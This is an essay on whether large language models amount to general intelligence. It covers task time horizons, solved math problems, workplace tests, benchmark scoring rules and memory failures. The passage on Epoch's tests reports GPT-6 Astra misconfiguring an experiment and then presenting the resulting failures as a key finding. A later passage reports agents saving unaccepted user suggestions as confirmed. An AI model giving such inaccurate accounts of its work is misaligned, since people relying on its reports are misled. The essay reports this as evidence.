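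The claim was already doubtful when the reply appeared. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that in January the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.6 then reached about 12. She doesn't take the second number literally, since METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November METR had added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models have also improved quickly at the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went in six months from struggling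 to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and the figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers with an early "No". Quattrociocchi and colleagues would now have a stronger case if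 they said that models struggle with long work whose quality is hard to check.

#### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Models had also solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played this down, saying that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. They also cited the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that the solutions came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques.

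This no longer describes what AI can do in mathematics. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in the field, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had not overlooked that problem, since the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. It is harder to judge how far such proofs recombine known techniques. But human mathematicians build on known techniques too, so recombination wouldn't by itself show a lack of intelligence.

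Agüera y Arcas suggested this kind of test a few months before the reply. In an interview published in December 2025, he told Crockett that olympiad problems weren't ideal, since people had already solved them and the solutions might be in the training data. A test of only unsolved conjectures would avoid this problem. He called it a "golden" test, because any score above zero would mean that a model had done something both correct and creative. Models have now passed it. He also thought that passing such a test was too much to require of an intelligent system, because most people would fail.

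Passing the golden test counters the claim that LLMs can only repeat what they have read. It is much weaker evidence of generality, because a program built only to prove theorems could pass and still be as narrow as Deep Blue. The evidence is stronger when the model can do other things as well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and people also use that model for everyday writing and programming.

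#### Office work

The economic evidence in the reply was weak from the start. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 for the claim that models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. Those papers estimated which jobs AI was likely to affect but didn't test models in those jobs, and today's models are far better. The reply also cites a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. It is too early to check this forecast. Productivity also depends on how quickly firms change the way they work, so a small rise wouldn't show that the models lack general intelligence.

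Some evidence of a large effect comes from one unusual workplace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

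Epoch AI has tested the claim more directly by giving six models its own work and grading them against the requirements it would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because every piece of work would have needed revising or redoing. Fable 5.1, for example, had plenty of samples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

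Newer models still failed every task in November, but Hong found a large gap between the two best-known ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This is good evidence that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

Epoch's finding that models fail every task in its test is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it seems, for two reasons. First, the test excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Second, most people would also fail the tasks without training, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The comparison is less favourable to the models, though, if the person has a few months to learn the job.

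A similar pattern shows up in sales. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* describes a test of 49 models on 36 sales tasks, run by the company Rox. Most leading models scored 85% to 91% on average, but the best systems fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Those numbers are less contradictory than they seem. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has an 89% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of meeting all ten is

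0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

so small, ordinary errors are enough to spoil most of the work. The same would be true of a person who got each step right 89% of the time and never checked anything.

### Uneven ability

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz. The phrase implies that the model is general but its abilities are uneven.

Some of the unevenness in models' abilities is also common in people. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Nobody would be surprised by such a difference between two colleagues. In *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a stranger kind of unevenness, in which a model may do very well on one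 problem and then fail at another that a person would consider practically the same.

One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver who subtracts the five smaller ones gets 185. Several models did much worse on problems with such details than on the originals.

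Newer models may well get the kiwis right, and the evidence from 2026 is milder. In Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, the best models fell from about 97% to about 86% when they had to get four related questions right. If each model had a 97% chance on every question independently, it would get all four right about 89% of the time. Most of the drop therefore looks like occasional slips rather than models losing a skill when someone rewords the question.

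Mitchell also points out that tests designed for people assume the person taking them hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier problems or their solutions. Models can be right for the wrong reasons. One network learned to classify skin lesions partly by whether there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors often include a ruler when they photograph malignant lesions.

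The claim that we should judge machines by the same standard as people has a serious problem. Mitchell says that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but that this is not true of current AI. If so, the same exam result supports a much weaker conclusion about a model than about a student. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to agree that models have this weakness. He said in 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people."

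Chen and colleagues could answer that we don't have to infer a model's breadth from a few exams, since people have tried LLMs on an enormous range of tasks. That is a good answer about breadth, but it doesn't help much with a task that nobody has tried yet.

### Whether human error is a fair comparison

LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they make up facts, such as a book that doesn't exist, and present them as confidently as real ones. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and state them with confidence. Agüera y Arcas makes the same point with a story about a public debate in Seattle, where Mitchell said that LLMs lacked common sense. He responded by giving her three or four questions that models had apparently got wrong, and she got one wrong too. He added that he would have done no better, and that sceptics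 expect a computer to be right every time.

The story is a good answer to anyone who treats a single mistake as proof that a system isn't intelligent. But Mitchell's slip on stage doesn't answer her main complaint, which is about what kind of mistakes the models make and how hard they are to predict. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett both that LLMs make mistakes "just like us" and that they learn very differently from us. If they learn so differently, we should expect at least some of their mistakes to differ from ours.

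The philosopher Elisa Freschi argued at Daily Nous that the word "hallucination" hides the difference between a person who misremembers a date and a model that continues a text with the wrong pattern. She thinks the two are doing different things, so models can make mistakes that no person would. That may be true, but an unfamiliar kind of mistake isn't necessarily a sign of less ability. Someone who learned English as an adult may make mistakes that no native speaker would and still write it better than most native speakers.

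Unpredictability is a stronger objection. Another commenter at Daily Nous said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her answers might be wrong, and thought that her doubts would match her actual errors fairly well. The commenter called an LLM's errors completely unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment that supports a weaker version of this claim. People and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, though, the people often withheld judgement or became less confident, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material was explicitly uncertain.

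Epoch found that GPT-6 Astra, while running a pilot experiment on other models, set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A graduate student could make the same mistake, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

Epoch and METR both found that models do better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. A manager can therefore predict fairly well which kinds of work will need more checking, so "completely unpredictable" is too strong a description of model errors. It is harder to predict which particular answers will be wrong. People also sometimes misjudge what they know, and an overconfident expert can do a lot of damage.

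The comparison with human error is therefore a fair way to show that mistakes don't rule out general intelligence, since everyone makes them. It is less fair when Chen and colleagues use it to suggest that a model's mistakes are no more worrying than a person's. If an accountant says she is sure about everything except the foreign income, her client can have just that part checked, but if a model presents every line with equal confidence, someone has to check the whole tax return.

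## Ways to measure generality, and what they say of current models

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want to judge general intelligence with a scorecard, yet they also see a sharp break between narrow and general systems. Most scorecards researchers have proposed show no such break. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the number of tasks an AI can do and its skill at each both vary continuously, so any cut-off for AGI is arbitrary, though he thinks the human level is a natural place for one. Anyone who puts it there still has to choose which tasks to count and how to combine the results, and those choices can determine whether a system passes.

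### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would suit any machine. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which they thought would work badly for machines that might far exceed people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start instead from the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a board game. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

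Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and it can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

Two of their examples are very simple. In one, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round and gets a reward only if its choice differs from the last one. In the other, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two rounds, but an agent that considers only its next reward will never climb on purpose.

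Suppose these two environments and chess were the only ones, and their shortest programs were 3, 5 and 10 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The table uses made-up rewards to compare a chess specialist with a simple learner that can't play chess.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating choices | 1/8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Slide | 1/32 | 0 | 0.2 |
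| Chess | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.001 | 0.044 |

The learner scores about 45 times as high as the specialist. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They write that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

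On this measure, generality is a matter of degree, with no threshold at which an agent becomes general. Scores range from agents that act at random up to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with infinite computing power.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K for an environment, you would have to check that no shorter program generates it, but some programs run forever and there is no general method for telling which ones will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning the definition into a practical test.

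The weights are also a problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. If the computer in the example had chess built in, so that the chess program needed only 2 bits, the specialist would score 0.25 and win easily. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and reasonably simple computers.

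Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity as a basis for the definition. Favouring simple environments also puts LLMs at a disadvantage, because much of what they do well is in complex settings such as a law office. A program that generated a law office would be enormous, so competence there would add almost nothing to the score. People might not do especially well either. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms would outscore us.

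### Levels of AGI

Legg later co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a scale that does compare machines with people. The scale rates performance and generality separately. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

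| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
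| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, they judged the best chatbots "competent" at short essays and simple programs but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI".

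The label partly supports Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, since it classes chatbots as general. Morris and colleagues agree with the *Noema* essay that generality is crucial. They object that a model which can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, isn't yet performing well enough. They think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier ideas of AGI best, and that OpenAI's definition, which is about outperforming people at most valuable work, is closer to "Exceptional AGI". People who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what the models can do, but mean different rows of this table by "AGI".

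Morris and colleagues distinguish five levels of performance but only two kinds of breadth. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised them for treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose levels of generality too, one of which requires an agent to operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. Such levels would make it easier to classify Gato, the DeepMind system that learned 604 tasks but struggled with new ones.

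A 2025 revision of the levels paper kept the rating of "Emerging AGI". In spring 2026 Todd agreed that models had not reached the competent level, writing that they were still worse than nearly everyone at managing a project lasting more than a couple of days, resisting scams, and judging how confident to be in an answer. Both judgments predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Today's best models could plausibly match the median skilled adult on most tasks that take a few hours and have a clear answer, but it is much less clear that they do so on most cognitive tasks overall. The levels paper can't settle this because Morris and colleagues deliberately left the list of tasks to others.

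### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones. The paper's more than thirty co-authors include Gary Marcus, who in 2023 had rejected the claim that AGI was already here.

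The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
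| Working memory | Keeping track of a list as it changes | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling specific past events | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

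The total more than doubled in two years, but it doesn't cover the models of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues give totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses scores from their table. Todd expected GPT-5.4, running as an agent with suitable software, to outscore GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would get full marks in every domain.

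Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the domains equally because they wanted to prioritise breadth. Speed at simple tasks, such as reading and reacting to a signal, therefore counts as much as all of mathematics. If they had counted knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning double, GPT-5 would have scored 66%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the theory fixes the structure of the domains but not the weights or the way of combining scores, and that these choices can affect the verdict. The list of domains leaves out smell, touch and bodily coordination because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure minds rather than sensors or limbs.

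A well-educated person who was born deaf would fall short of a 100% pass mark. She would lose most of the points for auditory processing and score little more than 90%, yet nobody would doubt that she had general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are describing what well-educated adults can typically do, not setting a test that each of them must pass. Their standard is a sensible description of human-level AI, but it is less convincing as a minimum for general intelligence.

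### Learning a new skill from a few examples

A system could in principle master all these domains with enough practice. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this is the trouble with most tests of AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, and that skill doesn't imply a general ability to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Someone who plays decent chess after ten games would be more intelligent, other things being equal, than someone who needs ten thousand.

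His tests, the ARC-AGI series, therefore use problems that the solver shouldn't have met before. The first two versions consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed blue outline with yellow. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

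*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. But calling the puzzles easy for humans may be slightly overstated, since the average person scored 64% on ARC-AGI-1 in a larger sample that Google DeepMind used for comparison.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games. The scores below come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

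| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 100% in just over four months. But a good result on one version of ARC-AGI may predict little about results on another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but scores close to zero on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

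The best models also learn the games efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had predicted that people would stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. The result is strong evidence against the view that models succeed only by trying everything.

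The lower of Astra's two scores, 62.7%, comes from a set-up where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. GPT-6 scores 99.95% on the leaderboard, so the top scores in the table probably come from software that also preserves a model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should need only the notes.

By this measure the best models come close to AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. But it doesn't claim that Astra qualifies, because the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals. It had also warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't raise its standard in response to Astra's result. The count of actions starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training. It also leaves out what human players learned in childhood, though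 they had read far less than the model.

### A profile with no total

In Google DeepMind's newest proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties that they think a general system needs. The proposal, which Legg again co-wrote, has no single score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

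For each of the ten faculties, testers would give the AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. They would then calculate the percentage of people the AI outperformed. A system might, for example, do better than 99% of people in reasoning and 20% in attention.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate this only with imaginary systems and don't assess any current model, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create such tests.

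Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but most people would not be above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and scores that follow a bell curve, the figure would be only one in eleven.

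They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, since developers increasingly sell models and software as one product. They admit this has a drawback, because a model then counts as more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a good example.

### Averages and weakest domains

Imagine a system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

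- The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds them and divides by ten: (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%.
- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root: (90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%.
- The minimum is simply the lowest score: 0%.

If the pass mark for general intelligence were 75%, this system would pass comfortably on the average and fail completely on the other two rules. A system that scored 70% in everything would get 70% on all three, so it would rank below the uneven system on the average but above it on the other two.

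Real models are uneven enough for this to matter. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated GPT-5's score from an earlier version of the ten-domain table, in which its average was 58%. The geometric mean was 16%, but only because he replaced the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10%, and the true zero would have given zero. Fourati's own measure averages the results over a range of rules, from the ordinary average to one much harsher than the geometric mean. It gives GPT-5 a score of 24%.

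Fourati argues that this score is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. That match now looks like a coincidence, because models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and a model could do that and still score very low on Fourati's measure if it stayed at zero in one of the ten domains.

The argument is partly about how far away AGI is, rather than which systems qualify. No domain can score above 100%, so an average of 100% requires full marks in every domain, and all three rules give the same result when that is the pass mark. They differ only in how they rate systems that fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore report that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI without counting a system that scores zero in a domain as AGI.

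If a model improves greatly in nine domains but still scores zero in the tenth, it has become more capable, and the average shows that progress. It is also not affected much by a bad test in one domain. But the average lets strengths make up for the complete absence of an ability, however important that ability is.

The case for using the minimum is that many activities need several abilities at once. A project manager who plans brilliantly but can't understand what her colleagues want will not finish the project, and better planning won't help. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, similarly describe a system's level of AGI as the "floor" beneath its uneven abilities. However, the minimum doesn't reflect anything above that floor, and it depends heavily on which domains are listed. Adding a domain can lower the minimum but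 never raise it, and adding smell, for example, would give every chatbot a score of zero.

Fourati prefers rules in between because abilities support one another, as when reasoning relies on working memory. The geometric mean rewards balance but still gives some credit for strengths. It behaves very strangely when a score is near zero, as happens when the imaginary system's weakest domain improves.

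| Weakest domain | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81.1% | 57% | 1% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Raising the score in one domain from 0% to 1% raises the geometric mean from 0% to 57%. No test of memory or hearing is accurate enough to justify such a large change in the overall score.

The levels of AGI use another rule, which counts how many tasks a system does well enough. Morris and colleagues think the required share should be very high but probably not 100%, since people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. If each domain supplied a tenth of the tasks, the imaginary system could pass at a required share of 90% and fail at 95%. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

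Most of these disputes matter only because models' scores vary so much between domains. Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, expects AI to meet different definitions of AGI at widely separated dates because its abilities are so uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues propose measuring this unevenness by comparing a model with people on each task and calculating how widely the results spread. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations above the average human contestant in a mathematics competition and one below the average person on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Pro was above average on both, and the spread fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, but they show that a newer model can be less uneven as well as better.

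None of the rules depends on which domain is weak. A deaf lawyer can do her job well by reading transcripts and using an interpreter, so her zero for hearing is little guide to the range of things she can do. A lawyer who couldn't reason couldn't do the job, even with perfect scores in the other nine domains. Both an average and a minimum would score the two lawyers the same. To judge whether a zero stops a system from being general, we have to know how many other tasks depend on the missing ability and whether the system can do them another way.

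## The objection from long-term memory

Voss's main reason for not calling LLMs AGI, that their core models cannot learn in real time, is one form of an argument with two premises:

1. A system has general intelligence only if it learns durably from experience.
2. A deployed LLM does not learn durably from experience.
3. So a deployed LLM does not have general intelligence.

Both premises sound plausible. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new from one session to the next can "really be called generally intelligent". But the premises are loosely worded. Learning durably might mean remembering last Tuesday or getting better at a job over a year. "A deployed LLM" could mean the network alone or the whole product, which often includes software for saving notes. The second premise is close to true of the network but much less clearly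 true of the product.

### Where an assistant could keep a correction

Suppose a caterer uses an AI assistant to write quotes. On Monday it adds £10 for delivery, a figure from her old price list. She tells it that delivery outside the city now costs £15. On Friday she asks for a quote for a wedding in a village, and she expects to see £15.

Researchers borrow their terms for kinds of memory from psychology. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of assistants that answer questions about building designs, separates long-term memory, which lasts across sessions, from working memory (what the agent needs for the current request) and short-term memory (the conversation so far). Long-term memory can hold facts (the £15 charge), past events (Monday's complaint), and skills and routines (how to put a quote together).

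The model's weights do not change between Monday and Friday. They hold what it learned in training, so it can still add up a bill, but they contain nothing about the new charge. With only its weights and the old price list, it will write £10 again.

The context window will hold the correction if the caterer carries on with Monday's conversation. But the conversation keeps growing. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, and the model has to take in everything so far each time, then over 100 exchanges it processes

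1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

which is about fifty times the length of the conversation. Developers can save some of this work by reusing earlier calculations, but Hendrycks and colleagues still consider long windows an expensive substitute for long-term memory, and one that fails when a task takes days or weeks. When the window fills up, the software may replace the older part with a summary, which can lose or change details. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a customer has returned defective headphones and wants a refund, but the summary has the customer keeping them and asking for a replacement. The caterer's summary might keep "£15" and drop "outside the city".

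Stored notes keep information available without keeping the whole conversation. Software saves a line such as "delivery outside the city: £15" and puts it into the context window when it seems relevant. OpenAI began adding such notes to ChatGPT in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, both agents, have fixed procedures for saving memories and skills, and according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the agent has some choice about what to keep.

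The last option is to retrain the model. Her provider serves all its customers with the same weights, so it can't sensibly put one caterer's delivery charge into them. It would have to train a separate set of weights for her, or at least a small add-on.

### How notes go wrong

A note helps only if the software writes it correctly, finds it again on Friday, and the model then uses it.

Even deciding whether to write a note is difficult, because some corrections are temporary. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that responds to a correction by adding, updating or deleting a note, or by doing nothing. It is designed to leave out corrections that matter only for the current task. If the system misclassified the caterer's remark, it could lose the new charge or apply it to every customer.

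*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had in their notes after a long history with a user. After a revision, Hermes still had the outdated value in 27% to 47% of cases. OpenJarvis kept limits such as "outside the city" for only 4% to 11% of the stored proposals that had them. Both agents also saved suggestions the user had never accepted, and recorded 86% to 100% of these as confirmed.

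A successful correction may not last, either. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes placed it in a bathroom when it was in a kitchen, and described an empty metal pot as containing an unknown substance. An update fixed the location but not the description of the pot, and after a later update the location was wrong again.

A conclusion can also stay in memory after the fact it was based on has been corrected. If the assistant had saved Monday's total as well as the delivery charge, correcting the charge would leave the total wrong. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measures this with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it.

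Mistaken notes about how to do a job are worse, since an agent may apply them many times. One agent in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) had a guideline to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest. The guideline had looked trustworthy because the agent had reached it in many separate episodes. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature removes outdated entries from an agent's memories and settles contradictions in favour of the most recent value. This would help the caterer, because £15 is newer than £10, but it might do harm if she had charged a friend £5 on Wednesday, because £5 would then be the most recent price.

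It would help her to ask the assistant to change its notes, not just mention the right price. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that go along with a user's claim and then save it. Editing the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two rounds of editing reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, although about three-quarters of the saved claims remained.

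The model can also fail to use a correct, available note. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tested 13 memory systems on 835 items of information about 20 users, repeating the questions as each user's history grew. Gemini 3 Flash, which read the whole history in its context window, correctly answered 66% of questions about a fact's current state at the two earliest checkpoints and 40% at the two latest. Its score on questions about how a fact had changed fell from about 32% to 11%. When systems answered wrongly, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. Most of the systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers, so newer models may well use the evidence better. But *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports the same weakness from a pilot study, in which agents had the correct fact in context but failed to act on it 45% to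 53% of the time.

The caterer's correction will therefore often survive until Friday, but she would be unwise to send the quote without checking it.

### A score of zero

Hendrycks and colleagues include a very similar case in their definition of AGI. A user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155. After the AI has had a week's worth of other experience, she starts a new session and asks for a calculation that depends on her weight. The AI should use the new figure without a reminder. Other items require it to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of experience, or to encrypt a message with a cipher it learned by name. It might also have to recall at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words, adding few that weren't there.

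GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of this, whether the items tested associations, stories or exact wording. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and say it would badly impair even a system with a total score of 90%.

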